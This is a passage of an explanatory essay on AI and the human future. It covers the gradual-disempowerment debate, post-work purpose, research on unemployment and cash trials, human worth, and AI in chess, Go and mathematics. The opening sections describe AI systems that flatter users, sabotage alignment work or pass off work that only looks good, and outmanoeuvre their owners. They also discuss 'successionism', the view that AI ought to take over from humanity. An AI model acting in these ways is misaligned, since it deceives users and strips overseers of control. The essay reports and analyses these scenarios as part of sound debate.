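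Competition by itself is more likely to leave one of thirty rulers in power than none. With no rivals left, that ruler could restore the checks. Competition would disempower everyone only if it continued without a winner or a truce until no one could take back control.

The winner could fail to restore the checks if he had come to rely on AI managers whose work he couldn't verify. Truthful assistants would help, but rulers may not want them. Another reply to Davidson points out that political leaders already regularly appoint and listen to bad advisers. In a scenario Davidson describes, AI companies find that customers prefer systems that flatter them, and that truthful systems make the company look bad. They stop selling truthful systems and then, to avoid admitting this to themselves, stop using them internally. Davidson thinks this is coherent but not very likely. AI has to be truthful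 wherever customers can check its answers, and that truthfulness may carry over to other subjects. Employees would also have good reasons to want an honest model for their own use.

The remaining possibility is that powerful people stop wanting control. Davidson imagines a world with about 20 leading AI companies and hundreds of smaller firms that adapt their models. People who give their AI systems more freedom get ahead, and they adopt beliefs that justify doing so, such as "successionism", the view that AI ought to take over from humanity. Doubters use less AI and own a shrinking share of the economy. Eventually, anyone who wants to compete has to use AI systems that take more than 99% of the value they create for their own projects. A minority who kept their old values could keep their share of the world's wealth by having their AI systems copy whatever strategy worked for the others.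 But if that share was below 1%, they couldn't do much about the rest.

Davidson found this story more convincing than he expected, but he still thinks such a large change in values is unlikely. Cultures often change because older generations die, and he assumes people will live much longer. A commenter replies that old people usually lose their influence well before they die, as they stop working and lose touch, and that the same would happen to almost everyone in an automated economy. This is a good reply, although the rulers would presumably be the last to lose touch.

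This change of values seems the most plausible way for the thirty to lose control, because they or their chosen successors would give their power away without anyone having to outwit or defeat them.

### AI that is loyal to institutions

In his reply to Davidson, Kulveit points out that their disagreement partly depends on what "aligned" means. It might mean that an AI system does what its developer wants and approves, and handles conflicts between those wants in a way that isn't egregiously bad. Kulveit thinks everyone could lose control to systems like that. If "aligned" means that a system does what humanity would want on reflection, he agrees with Davidson that this could not happen. They still disagree about the weaker kind of alignment, because Davidson answers that even this would leave him much less worried about gradual disempowerment than about AI that seeks power.

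Kulveit expects the AI in a ministry or company to be loyal to the institution rather than to the person at its head. He thinks it is a mistake to imagine a few dozen people controlling states and large companies, because the people nominally in charge often serve the institution more than they control it. His example is Britain's tax authority, His Majesty's Revenue and Customs, which descends from organisations that have collected customs duties since about the thirteenth century. Kings once had a large say in what the duties were and could spend the proceeds. Officials still collect taxes in the king's name, but he no longer has much say in what the taxes are or how the money is spent.

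One commenter replies that kings didn't lose their power quietly. The English beheaded Charles I and drove out James II, and the French beheaded Louis XVI, after which other kings found it wise to give way. The commenter thinks the equivalent for AI would be a violent takeover of some countries, followed by the surrender of the rest. The history of kings shows that formal authority can outlast effective authority by centuries. But the kings lost their power to other people, so their history doesn't show that all humans could lose effective authority.

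Kulveit also presents a dilemma. If a government's AI systems are loyal to the state, everyone in office, including the president, may end up merely approving what the systems propose. If the systems are loyal to the president personally, the country has become a dictatorship, which its institutions and citizens would fight to prevent. Davidson asks why the people in office wouldn't foresee the first outcome and change the systems' goals, and why systems loyal to the state wouldn't pursue its official purposes, such as protecting its people.

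The law may forbid the people in office from changing the AI systems' goals. Preventing any president or general from redirecting the systems is a sensible protection against coups. But the more thoroughly a country prevents small groups from changing the goals, the harder it becomes for anyone to change them, so a safeguard against power concentration can bring total disempowerment closer. A country could reduce this problem by allowing only a large majority of citizens, voting in a referendum, to redirect the systems.

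Institutions often pursue something other than their official purpose. A benefits agency exists to help people in need, but its minister may judge it by how little it spends. An AI system that served the agency's interests well would then become very good at turning applicants away. This illustrates the claim that AI will act on existing bad incentives more effectively than people do.

Kulveit (2025) argues in *Individual AI representatives don't solve Gradual Disempowerement* that giving everyone a personal AI representative wouldn't solve the problem either. He supposes, for illustration, that individual humans account for 60% of the world's purposeful activity, and companies and states for 20% each. If individuals get AI systems, companies and states will get them too, and can afford better ones. Someone who sues a large company today may face a stronger legal team, but its members are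 still human, so the person has some chance of outsmarting them. In future, a cheap personal model might face the most powerful model available, running for as long as the company is willing to pay.

Kulveit also expects institutions to gain more than individuals from the same technology. A human brain is good at running one person, but a company has to divide its thinking among many people, and information gets lost between them. Its AI systems could share all their information and follow a single plan. Personal AI representatives would serve people with different wishes, so they could not coordinate as easily. He concludes that representatives would help somewhat, but that people also need a state designed to empower its citizens.

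A commenter on Kulveit's post adds that wealthy people could buy smarter and faster representatives, and that careless people would let theirs act with less supervision, so the winners would tend to be people who were already powerful and acted recklessly. That may well be true, but it describes power concentration, in which some people keep control. Kulveit's own argument similarly explains how most people could lose out to companies and states. It applies to the owners and rulers only if an institution's AI can also outmanoeuvre the people who pay for it and decide its purpose.

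### Whether AI could stay partly aligned

Gradual disempowerment differs most from other AI risks if the systems are partly aligned with their users, so that they don't try to seize power but also don't look after people's real interests. Davidson suspects this partial alignment would be unstable. During the several years that disempowerment took, people could set millions of superhuman systems to work on alignment, each thinking over a hundred times as fast as a human. If these systems were aligned enough to make progress, their successors would be better aligned and make more progress. If they weren't, they might sabotage the work, in which case the danger would be an ordinary AI takeover. Or they might produce work that only looked good, which Davidson thinks people would probably notice.

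Davidson's argument is weaker if alignment gets harder as AI does more complicated work. Suppose each generation of systems removes half of the faults it inherits, but its harder tasks create five new ones. Whatever the starting number, the number of faults settles at 5/0.5 = 10. Even if better-aligned systems remove 90% of the faults they inherit, it settles at about 5.6. Partial alignment can therefore last, although the faults may be too few to matter. Davidson suggests that alignment might get harder in this way, and that companies might devote a shrinking share of their effort to it.

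Some faults are also hard to detect. Developers can train a system to write correct software by running the software, but they can't easily test whether its advice will turn out well for someone thirty years later. Other faults are easy to detect, but users like them. Users of the chatbot Claude gave above-average ratings to conversations that could distort their beliefs, so a company might know how to remove this fault and decide not to. Kulveit's co-author expects the safest systems to perform considerably worse than others. If so, competition could keep companies from using a solution they already had.

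Davidson's claim is therefore persuasive for faults that people can detect and want to fix, but much less so for flattery and for harm that takes decades to appear. These last two faults matter most for a gradual loss of control.

### Whether AI progress would continue

In his August 2026 critique, Jedlička also objects that Kulveit and colleagues, Kasirzadeh and others assume uninterrupted progress in AI. He expects people to fight back, and cites the Luddites, English textile workers who smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812, and the farm workers who attacked threshing machines in the early 1830s. He points out that the workers AI threatens are often highly skilled and may be better at organising, as American screenwriters were when they demanded rules on AI in 2023. He imagines conflict between "AI-loyalists", whose incomes depend on the industry, and "anti-AI radicals", who have lost their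 work or their independence. Some people may also rebel against AI that is supposed to care for them, because people tend to resist whatever restricts a freedom they value.

Jedlička uses the term "social singularity" for the point at which such reactions become strong enough to redirect AI. If that point came early enough, widespread belief in a prediction of disempowerment could keep the prediction from coming true.

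The Luddites are an awkward example for him, since the looms stayed and, as he says, the direct effect of such revolts often didn't last. He also accepts that a failed uprising can strengthen the existing order. Kulveit and colleagues think AI-assisted security forces could prevent a revolution. But if those forces obey a ruler, the result is again power concentration.

A stronger objection is that countries differ. Kulveit and colleagues describe a global and permanent loss of control, while Jedlička expects AI to spread at different speeds in the United States, China and the European Union, which have very different laws and labour protections. A single country still governed by its people would be an exception to the claim that every human loses control, but an important one only if it kept pace well enough to influence the rest of the world.

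AI progress could also stop because society had become unable to sustain it. Jedlička doesn't make this argument, but *Short-Term Gain, Long-Term Fragility* (2026) gives it some support. The paper argues that organisations that replace workers with AI see the savings immediately, while the loss of human capability stays hidden. With fewer junior jobs, fewer people become experts, until a society no longer knows how to maintain the systems it depends on.

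AI currently depends on chip factories, power grids and data centres that people build and repair. For gradual disempowerment to become total, machines would have to be able to do all of this work before the last human experts retire. If human expertise ran out first, AI would break down before everyone had lost control. People might then regain their influence, though perhaps in conditions closer to the collapse that Kasirzadeh describes. If machines could already do the work, they would keep running without human experts, and nobody would know how to take over from them.

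## Purpose in a world where no one has to work

A society could keep control of its machines, share their output fairly and still leave its citizens with nothing useful to do. The economist John Maynard Keynes, in *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren* (1930), thought rich countries would face a version of this problem by about 2030. He predicted that their living standards would by then be four to eight times higher, and that people would prefer to spend their energy on something other than getting richer.

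Keynes suggested the essay's famous fifteen-hour week, worked in three-hour shifts, as a way to share out whatever work remained, because he thought people would need some work to feel content. He didn't claim that the economy would need fifteen hours from everybody. He argued that evolution had fitted human beings for the struggle to survive, so the end of that struggle would deprive them of their "traditional purpose". His evidence was the rich of his own day, most of whom he thought had used their freedom badly. He also mentioned well-off wives who no longer had to cook or clean but found nothing they enjoyed more. Their example is weak evidence about human nature, because many employers in 1930 refused to hire married women, and the wives may have suffered more from exclusion than from leisure.

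Average incomes in Britain and the United States are now within the range Keynes predicted, but working hours have fallen much less than he expected. Nick Bostrom guesses in a 2024 interview, Clearer Thinking's *The path to utopia*, that people work perhaps 25% less, which would turn a 48-hour week into a 36-hour one. He says people took most of their gains as consumption, much of it to outdo their neighbours. Keynes recognised that the desire for superiority might be insatiable, but he underestimated how long it would keep people working. Project Syndicate's *Labor's Paradise Lost* puts more weight on distribution, because the well-off took most of the productivity gains after the 1980s, when hours stopped falling.

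Wanting more won't keep people in work if machines do every job better and more cheaply. Bostrom imagines two billionaires who each want the world's largest yacht. Economic growth can't satisfy both, but taking a job wouldn't help either of them buy a longer yacht, because a machine would do the same work for pennies.

### Losing a job, the need to work, or any way to be useful

Dividends or a basic income could replace a worker's wages, but they couldn't make her useful to other people. A nurse who is dismissed while most people keep their jobs loses her pay, her colleagues and some of her standing. If she inherits a fortune instead, she no longer needs to work but can still nurse, and her patients still recover faster because of her. If machines can nurse better than any person, her patients are slightly better off without her help, even if she offers it for free.

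In *Deep Utopia*, Bostrom (2024) assumes that humanity develops superintelligent AI safely and uses it well, and asks what people would then live for. Hammerton (2024), in a review of the book, explains Bostrom's distinction between shallow redundancy, in which machines do virtually all paid work, and deep redundancy, in which they also do better at almost everything people might do for themselves. For example, exercise is pointless if tiny robots can condition a person's muscles overnight, and so is studying a language if a machine can write it directly into the brain.

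Bostrom considers shallow redundancy a fairly superficial problem. He proposes a leisure culture that teaches people to enjoy conversation, nature, sport and the arts, and to develop their talents without an employer. Bayesian Investor's *Deep Utopia* (2024) describes children and the retired as Bostrom's examples of people who don't work and feel no shame about it. Someone in 1800 might have struggled to imagine how much leisure both groups now have.

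Deep redundancy would probably arrive much later. In Bi (2025), *Transcript for Interview with Nick Bostrom*, Bostrom says that downloading a skill would require a machine to read perhaps trillions of connections in the brain, work out what they encode, and change them without damaging anything else. Until then, people who want to understand a book will still have to read it. Hammerton expects many readers to wonder why they should care about such a distant problem. Bostrom replies that choices about the long-term future may come soon, and that extreme cases help separate values that normally occur together, such as enjoying an activity and being needed for it.

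### A parent and an AI tutor

Suppose a mother spends an hour every evening teaching her daughter to read, though an AI tutor would have the girl reading fluently six months sooner. The Independent quotes Bostrom as suggesting that parents might one day be "slightly harming" their children by "DIY parenting". He proposes several sources of value that could survive deep redundancy, and they give the mother very different reasons to continue teaching.

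One item on Bostrom's list is pleasure, which he thinks people dismiss too quickly and which might matter more than anything else on the list. The mother could enjoy the lessons, but in his utopia she could have as much pleasure from any other activity, or from none, so pleasure gives her no particular reason to teach. People can also take pleasure in almost anything. In Greg Egan's novel *Permutation City*, a man alters his mind so that he loves making table legs on a lathe, and fills a warehouse with more than 160,000 of them.

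Bostrom therefore adds "experience texture", meaning that the pleasure comes with rich mental content, such as appreciating beauty or understanding something true. The mother could watch the tutor's lessons and marvel at how a child learns that marks on paper stand for sounds. She might see more in the lessons than she does now, but she would only be watching.

She could instead give herself an artificial purpose, a goal adopted for the sake of the activity. Golfers do this when they agree to move the ball only with a club. She might decide, for example, to teach her daughter to read without the tutor. But that would set her daughter back six months, whereas a golfer's rules make things harder only for the golfer. Artificial purpose therefore works poorly for activities meant mainly to benefit someone else.

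Other people can also give us purposes that nobody has to invent. If the daughter wants her mother to read with her, only her mother can do it. Bostrom argues that even a robot indistinguishable from the parent would lack the value of continuing that particular relationship. This seems to be his best answer, although it is a stronger reason for reading together than for teaching. The tutor could teach spelling, and the mother could read a bedtime story without trying to improve her daughter's vocabulary.

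Finally, Bostrom thinks people would notice "quiet values" that urgent needs now obscure. They include honouring ancestors, keeping up traditions and giving one's life a beautiful shape. The mother might teach her daughter a song that her own grandmother sang. A machine could teach the same song, but then the family wouldn't have handed it down.

The last two answers depend on what people continue to want. Spencer Greenberg, who interviews Bostrom for Clearer Thinking, mentions a friend who would still rather discuss her problems with him than with an AI, but no longer feels that way about all her friends. If the daughter came to prefer the machine's company at bedtime, her mother would lose that purpose too. Children also grow up, so parenthood alone couldn't fill a very long life.

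Still, a slight harm wouldn't oblige the mother to stop teaching. Parents already cook worse meals than restaurants and give worse tennis lessons than coaches, and few people think this wrongs their children. Insisting on treating a child's leukaemia at home would be different, because the harm would be serious. How much purpose remains for parents may depend on which tasks machines do better than they do, and by how much.

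According to Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review*, some of the purposes Bostrom thinks people would still have are gimmicky. For instance, one person could promise to be sad unless a friend climbs Everest, which would give the friend a real reason to climb it. A football team that a whole town cares about is a more natural version. The review also doubts that sport would survive if scientists fully understood the body, because a computer could then predict exactly how much weightlifters would lift after a year of the best possible training. Its favourite idea, which Bostrom mentions only in passing, is zones where utopia's rescue services don't operate and climbers can really die. Someone would have to decide whether to save a climber who had renounced rescue and then screamed for help.

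Even if all these sources of value survived, lives in deep utopia might lack meaning. The philosopher Thaddeus Metz argues that a meaningful life has to produce something good, which a redundant person can't do. Bostrom suggests that loving and appreciating what is good might be enough. Hammerton thinks this is plausible but points out that Bostrom doesn't defend it against rival theories, or explain how much pleasure would make up for a given loss of meaning. Without that explanation, nobody can say whether the mother has gained or lost overall.

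### Danaher's case against work

The philosopher John Danaher wants paid work to end. *In Defence of the Post-Work Future* (Danaher, 2019) defines work as activity people do for an economic reward, so raising a child or tending one's own garden doesn't count. Danaher accepts that many people like their jobs and doesn't claim they are fooling themselves. He objects to the system they work in, which lets employers dominate their staff, makes many jobs insecure, distributes rewards very unequally and takes over people's free time.

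He compares this to a collective action problem, in which each person acts sensibly and everyone ends up worse off. For example, an employee who answers emails at midnight may gain an advantage over a colleague, but once they both do it, neither has an advantage and both have lost their evenings. Danaher thinks technology makes this worse, because employers can watch and contact their staff anywhere.

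These complaints could equally support shorter hours and stronger unions. Danaher recognises this, so he also argues that life without work would be better than work at its best, provided everyone shares in what the machines produce. But machines that could replace most workers would also take over scientific discovery and much of the work of relieving suffering, which are among the activities people find most meaningful. The projects people would be free to pursue may therefore become pointless.

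*Automation and Utopia* (Danaher, 2019) lists several ways automation could harm people outside work. It could block their achievements, make the world harder to understand, monopolise their attention and manipulate them. It could also turn them into "moral patients", passive recipients of well-being who no longer change anything themselves. For example, a person might have excellent health, safe streets and a beautiful city without having contributed to any of them.

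One response is for people to merge with machines to remain useful. Danaher is wary of this because the technology might not work in time and carries its own risks. If it did work, it could also pull people back into the labour market he wants them to escape. He prefers a life of games, friendship and family.

Danaher takes his idea of a game from Bernard Suits, who in *The Grasshopper* (1978) imagines a utopia where machines meet every need. According to Suits, a game has a goal that people could describe without mentioning the game, such as getting a ball into a hole. Its rules forbid the most efficient ways of reaching the goal, and the players accept the rules because they make the game possible. Danaher adds that a game must serve no larger purpose. A carpenter who makes tables by hand for pleasure, when machines make better ones for almost nothing, is therefore playing a game.

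Danaher gives three arguments for such a life. People could master a craft for its own sake, whereas today a carpenter who needs to make a living may have to cut corners. They would also have more time for what the philosopher Hannah Arendt called action, meaning creative and unpredictable activity among other people, including politics. And they would be freer, because nobody who had enough to live on would need to please an employer.

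His argument about politics depends on people keeping effective authority over decisions. If ministers only approved what AI systems proposed, political debate would also be a game, though the participants might not realise it. Games also solve only part of the problem of moral patients, because a chess player acts and achieves something on the board but still passively receives food, medicine and government.

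### Whether winning a game is worth anything

Many people would feel that a life of games lacks something because nothing else depends on who wins. Unlike a doctor's brilliant diagnosis, which saves a patient, a brilliant chess move only wins a game.

Danaher answers that the skills, friendships and disappointments in games are real. He adds that people might have a duty to leave important tasks to machines. If driverless cars were much safer, insisting on driving would wrongly endanger other people. Thomas Hurka argues in *Games and the Good* (2006) that difficult achievements are valuable in themselves, so winning a harder game is worth more. C. Thi Nguyen objects in *Defending Games* that achievement alone can't explain why people play as they do. He gives at least as much weight to the aesthetic experience of the struggle, such as the grace of a climber's movements. Friends at a party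 may try hard to win a silly game and forget the result by morning. On Nguyen's view they haven't wasted the evening, because they tried to win only for the sake of the struggle.

Nguyen's view also helps address the worry about weightlifting, because a perfect forecast would spoil the contest for spectators but not necessarily the lifting for the competitors.

Suits's reply is more radical. He argues that people do useful things because they lack something, such as food or health, so usefulness is a sign that the world is still imperfect. A doctor's diagnosis, for example, matters only because somebody is ill, and nobody would make a person ill to give the doctor something to do. Once nothing was lacking, the only activities left would be those people already wanted to do for their own sake.

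This reply works well against people who mourn the loss of their usefulness in deep redundancy, where working as a doctor when a better machine is available saves nobody who would otherwise have died. It is weak while the world still has problems people can help to solve, because someone who withdraws into games when their neighbours need nurses neglects something important. Games therefore seem a good fallback if people stop being useful, but a poor reason to make that happen sooner.

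Suits himself had doubts, and near the end of *The Grasshopper* he imagines his utopians deciding that lives spent on games are hardly worth living. They begin to persuade themselves that hand-built houses are better than machine-built ones and that scientific problems solved long ago need solving again. Danaher's blog, Philosophical Disquisitions (2018), discusses a different objection from the philosopher Christopher Yorke. Suits urges people to start devising wonderful games for utopia but never describes one, so Yorke doubts that anyone can understand what he is recommending. Chess and mountaineering suggest that games can absorb some people for decades, but they don't show that games could absorb everyone for life.

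### Unemployment and retirement

The classic study of life without work is *Marienthal* (1933), by the social scientists Marie Jahoda, Paul Lazarsfeld and Hans Zeisel. Marienthal was an Austrian village whose textile factory closed during the Depression, leaving about three-quarters of families with nobody in work. The researchers interviewed the villagers, collected diaries and timed people walking down the main street. Library loans fell by about half between 1929 and 1931, although borrowing had become free and the researchers had thought that people with more spare time might read more. The men, who had the most time, walked more slowly than the women, who still had households to run.

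Jahoda later concluded that a job provides more than money. It structures the day, brings people into contact with others outside their family, involves them in a shared purpose, gives them status and keeps them active. She called these benefits latent functions because people rarely take a job for them, and they are easy to overlook until the job is gone.

The evidence from Marienthal can't separate the effects of losing these functions from the effects of poverty. Families lived on tiny relief payments, which the authorities could withdraw from anyone who earned a little on the side, including a man who played the harmonica for money. The villagers were poor and had reason to avoid useful activity.

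Later studies are larger and make better comparisons. *Unemployment Impairs Mental Health* (Paul and Moser, 2009) combined 237 studies that compared people at one time with 87 that followed them over time. On average, 34% of unemployed people had psychological problems, compared with 16% of people in work. Distress rose when people lost a job and fell when they found one, so the gap doesn't exist only because unhappy people are less employable. The harm was greater in countries with weak unemployment protection, which suggests that money explains some of it. But *Why Are the Unemployed So Unhappy?* (Winkelmann and Winkelmann, 1998), which followed German men, found that losing a job reduced life satisfaction far more than the lost income could explain.

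Losing a job to retirement does much less harm than losing it to unemployment. In *Changing Identity*, Hetschko, Knabe and Schöb (2014) used a long-running German survey to follow people as they officially retired. Life satisfaction hardly changed for people who retired from a job, but it rose markedly for those who had been unemployed, even though they had no job before or after. The main change for them was that nobody expected them to look for work any more.

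A small amount of work may also provide most of the benefit. *A Shorter Working Week for Everyone* (Kamerāde et al., 2019) used survey data from about 70,000 British adults and found that jobless people who started working eight paid hours a week or less gained about as much in mental health as those who started working full time. By that measure, Keynes's three hours a day would have been more than enough. But people who work short hours may differ from others in ways the survey missed, and even one day of paid work a week still gives someone the status of a worker.

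### Lottery winners and cash payments

Lotteries are useful to researchers because chance decides who becomes rich. *Long-Run Effects of Lottery Wealth on Psychological Well-Being* (Lindqvist, Östling and Cesarini, 2020) surveyed more than 3,000 Swedish lottery players between 5 and 22 years after the draw. Players who won large prizes were more satisfied with their lives, and this effect showed no sign of fading. The effect was small, about 0.04 of a standard deviation for each $100,000 won, and the effects on happiness and mental health were even smaller.

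These results are weak evidence about idleness because most winners kept working. In an earlier study of Swedish lotteries, Cesarini and colleagues (2017) found that winners reduced their yearly earnings by only about 1% of the prize, so someone who won a million kronor would earn roughly 11,000 kronor less a year. People who could afford to cut back evidently found reasons to keep working, though for many of them the prize was too small to live on.

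Danaher cites earlier basic-income experiments as evidence that people with a guaranteed income don't become idle. More recent trials broadly support him.

- In Finland, the government gave 2,000 unemployed people €560 a month in 2017 and 2018, whether or not they found work. Recipients later rated their lives at 7.3 out of 10 on average, and a comparison group of unemployed people gave 6.8. But only 31% of recipients and 20% of the comparison group answered the survey, so the difference may partly reflect who replied.
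- In Texas and Illinois, the research organisation OpenResearch gave 1,000 people on low incomes $1,000 a month for three years and a comparison group $50. Recipients worked between one and two hours a week less, and spent more of their time on leisure than on anything else they took up. Their mental health improved in the first year, but the improvement had disappeared by the second.
- In Germany, researchers gave 122 people aged 21 to 40, all living alone, €1,200 a month for three years. Recipients went on working about 40 hours a week on average and became more satisfied with their lives than the comparison group.

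The trials show that modest payments don't make most people stop working, but they can't show how people fare without work. A participant who knows the money will stop after three years has good reason to keep a job, and a lottery winner who quits still lives among people who work.

| Group | Enough income without a job | Most other adults work | Can still help others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unemployed people | Usually not | Yes | Yes |
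| Retired people | Usually | Yes | Yes |
| Lottery winners | Only with very large prizes | Yes | Yes |
| People in cash trials | No | Yes | Yes |
| A society in shallow redundancy | Yes, if it shares income | No | Yes |
| A society in deep redundancy | Yes, if it shares income | No | Hardly ever |

No study covers a group in the position described in the last two rows. A wealthy leisure class comes closest to shallow redundancy, but its members had servants and tenants beneath them, and their idleness was a mark of rank, which it couldn't be if everyone were idle.

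### If nobody had a job

Joblessness might hurt less if everyone shared it. In *Unemployment as a Social Norm*, Clark (2003) used seven years of British survey data to show that unemployment reduced people's well-being less when more people in their region, or their own partner, were also out of work. Stutzer and Lalive (2004) found that unemployed people in Switzerland were less satisfied in towns where more voters had supported cutting unemployment benefits. Both results suggest that much of the pain comes from other people's expectations.

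Danaher makes a similar point about selfishness. A person who refuses to work today lives off other people's efforts, and others may reasonably resent it. There would be no reason for resentment if machines did the work and one person's leisure didn't leave more for others to do.

But people could still believe that a decent person ought to have a job, even if nobody had one. Marienthal was listless even though most of the neighbours were also out of work. Its people had grown up expecting to work and could compare themselves with their own past. The first generation without jobs would be in the same position, and some would remember being good at their work.

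Retirement and childhood are also less reassuring than Bostrom suggests, because both get their respectability from work. People admire a retired nurse partly for her forty years on the wards, and they accept that a child doesn't work because the child is preparing for adult life. A healthy 30-year-old who had never worked and never would has neither excuse. But if work disappeared for long enough, joblessness could become unremarkable, and later generations might not feel they needed an excuse.

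Status would then depend on something other than work. Keynes thought the desire to feel superior might be insatiable, and Danaher concedes that people would pursue fame through games. A society that ranked people by their skill at chess or singing would give people who were bad at both a new reason for shame, but unlike in the labour market, a low rank would not put anyone at risk of going hungry.

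Status is the only one of Jahoda's latent functions that depends mainly on comparison with others. A choir that rehearses every Tuesday can structure the week, bring neighbours together and keep them active, as a job does, and societies could do much more to support such groups. Shared purpose is harder to replace. A choir has one only as long as its members want to sing well together, whereas a volunteer ambulance crew has a purpose whether or not its members enjoy the work, because somebody may die if they stay at home. People could still choose to do such work without pay in shallow redundancy, but in deep redundancy they wouldn't be needed, because a machine would reach the patient first.

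## Human identity when AI is more capable

If a machine always reaches the patient first, an ambulance crew loses a way of helping people, and perhaps also its pride in being good at the job. Many people have a more general fear that if AI does everything better than people, there may be nothing special left about being human. This fear conflates three questions. What sets humans apart from everything else? What gives a person worth, so that it is wrong to kill or neglect them? And what can a person take pride in?

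Being distinctive depends on comparison, so if a machine can write good jokes, humour no longer sets people apart. Worth doesn't have to depend on comparison. A hospital patient's claim to treatment is no weaker because someone cleverer is in the next bed. Pride often is comparative, but people have some choice about whom they compare themselves with. A sprinter who wins a club race doesn't mind that a motorbike would have beaten her. Some people may even be proud of the machines, though most will have had no part in making them. In *Offloading Ourselves*, an essay written for a council of public thinkers, Boyd asks whether making sand into machines that begin to surpass us should exalt or humble us.

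### What gives a person worth

Many philosophers have tied human worth to an ability, usually reason. In 1785 Immanuel Kant argued that a thing has a price if something equivalent could replace it, whereas beings who can reason about right and wrong have a dignity that nothing can replace. If worth increased with the ability to reason, a superhuman AI would be worth more than any person. But worth could instead depend only on having enough of the ability. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), John Rawls compared this kind of threshold to a circle, in which every point is equally inside, however far it is from the centre. On his view, anyone with a minimal capacity for a sense of justice is owed equal justice. An AI with a far greater capacity might be owed it too, which could cause serious conflicts over votes or resources, but it wouldn't make people worth any less.

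Accounts of this kind had a problem long before AI, because some humans never develop the ability in question. The philosopher Eva Kittay, whose daughter has severe cognitive disabilities, appeals to relationships instead. She argues that everyone is "some mother's child", even a person whom nobody loves now, because nobody survives infancy without care. That claim would still hold if AI surpassed Kittay's daughter at every task. It is less clear how the account applies to a machine that people love.

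Another secular account treats worth as a status. The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron describes human dignity as a high rank that societies once kept for nobles and now give to everybody. Rank never depended on being the most capable, and a duke kept his even if his servant was more able. On this account, humans would therefore keep their dignity even if AI surpassed them. But a rank can disappear when other people stop honouring it, as happened with Europe's nobles.

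*Antiqua et Nova* (2025), a Vatican note on artificial and human intelligence, bases human identity on relationships, embodied life and a religious form of status. It describes the person as a union of body and soul, whose intelligence grows through illness, friendship, reconciliation and sunsets. AI learns from data and lacks a body, so on this view it can imitate some products of human intelligence without thinking. The note adds that AI can't currently replicate moral discernment or form authentic relationships. In May 2025, Pope Leo XIV told the cardinals that developments in AI posed new challenges for the defence of human dignity, justice and labour.

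These claims about what AI lacks describe what makes humans distinctive, and some could turn out to be wrong. Robots already have bodies of a sort, and the word "currently" allows for change. But the Vatican doesn't base human worth on these claims. It says that a person's dignity comes from being created in the image of God and stays intact in someone who is unconscious or unable to use their abilities. A machine that surpassed people at everything, including moral discernment, wouldn't affect that argument. Readers who don't believe in God will need another basis for human worth, but Kittay's and Waldron's accounts would also hold if machines surpassed people.

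None of these accounts makes human worth depend on being the best at anything, but people may still treat one another as if it did. The Vatican warns that equating human and artificial intelligence too closely encourages people to value each other for the work they can do. The shame of the unemployed suggests that many people already value each other this way.

### What people call essentially human

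Psychologists have mostly studied human distinctiveness. Santoro and Monin suspected that people treat AI as a rival group and respond to its progress by stressing the attributes it lacks. They listed ten attributes that humans share with AI, such as using logic and remembering things, and ten that seemed distinctively human, such as humour, morality and love. About 200 people rated how capable humans and AI were of each, and their ratings confirmed the division.

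*In an Age of Ubiquitous AI* (Simmons, 2023) describes the main test. About 800 people read an article, half of them about the AI revolution and half about the remarkable attributes of trees, and then rated how essential various attributes were to being human. Those who had read about AI gave higher ratings to the attributes that distinguish humans from AI, but to the researchers' surprise, they didn't give lower ratings to the attributes humans share with AI. Santoro and Monin found the same pattern across four experiments with nearly 5,000 people, and in one of them merely mentioning AI's advances produced it.

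The participants gave their ratings just after reading, in the months before ChatGPT made such systems familiar, so the experiments can't show whether the effect lasts or survives daily use of AI. Later findings are mixed. In three experiments with 920 people, participants who saw robots as more capable of planning and acting called that capacity less essential to being human. Santoro and Monin had looked for this downgrading and not found it. Jacobs, Pazhoohi and Kingstone, in *Large Language Models Have Divergent Effects on Self-Perceptions of Mind*, questioned people before and after they saw a chatbot's answers. Afterwards, participants rated their own capacities to act and feel more highly but considered these capacities less uniquely human. A survey of adolescents also found that those who used AI more saw humans as less unique, but it doesn't show which came first.

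A person could give any of these answers and still believe that everyone has equal worth. *AI induced dehumanization* reports a more worrying result, that AI with apparent social and emotional skills can make real people seem less human. The effect can reverse when the AI's abilities are clearly unlike a person's. If the finding holds up, a chatbot that seems to care could harm how people see one another more than a chatbot that is merely better at calculating.

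Defending human worth with a list of things machines can't do is also impractical, because anyone whose self-respect depended on the list would have to revise it every few years. Simmons mentions wedding vows and musical composition among the tasks that only humans did until recently.

### Chess and Go

Chess players have lived with superior machines longer than almost anyone. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, and for about two decades the best players have had no realistic chance against the best programs. Yet enormous numbers of people still take up the game, even though they can never be the best at it. Chess.com, the largest chess website, passed 100 million registered members in December 2022, though many of those accounts are idle. The figure isn't evidence that computers made chess more popular, because the pandemic and a popular television series brought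 in a lot of new players.

In 2016 AlphaGo, a Go program from Google DeepMind, beat the South Korean champion Lee Sedol by four games to one. Lee retired in 2019, at 36, and said that even if he became the top player there was "an entity that cannot be defeated". He had also fallen out with the Korean players' association, so AI may not have been his only reason. But he later said that he had learned Go as a kind of art and could no longer enjoy it. Most other leading professionals kept playing. Lee's pride seems to have depended on exploring the game further than anyone or anything else had, whereas players who mainly want to beat other people can still do so.

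Professional Go players have meanwhile improved. Shin and colleagues (2023) used a superhuman program to judge more than 5.8 million moves that professionals played between 1950 and 2021. The moves became significantly better after superhuman programs arrived, and players more often tried previously unrecorded moves. Some of this is surely memorised, because professionals now study openings with the same kind of program that Shin and colleagues used to judge the moves. A player can reasonably be proud of playing better than any champion of the 1990s, but perhaps not of having discovered how to play that well.

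Games also have a protection that most activities lack. Organisers ban computer help, and two people can still play a new game regardless of what machines have already achieved.

### Mathematics

A theorem can be proved for the first time only once. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 722 manuscripts, produced largely by an unreleased model, which it said solved or made significant progress on hundreds of open problems. Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) reports that the company's stated aim was to "enable further progress in mathematics". The manuscripts fall into 372 groups of results, some on famous problems such as the Riemann hypothesis. The mathematician Alex Kontorovich wrote that a human who achieved the Riemann result would win "an instant Fields Medal", according to Hindustan Times' *AI Solved One Math Problem and Everyone Freaked Out*.

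It is uncertain how much of this work will stand. OpenAI has already retracted or amended several papers, and one senior mathematician told Information Age that a paper on one of his favourite problems was so unintelligible that he would have rejected it as a journal editor. The Week's *Mathspocalypse now* (2026) reports that The Economist found only 127 of the papers come with code that guarantees their logic, and estimated that checking the work will take years.

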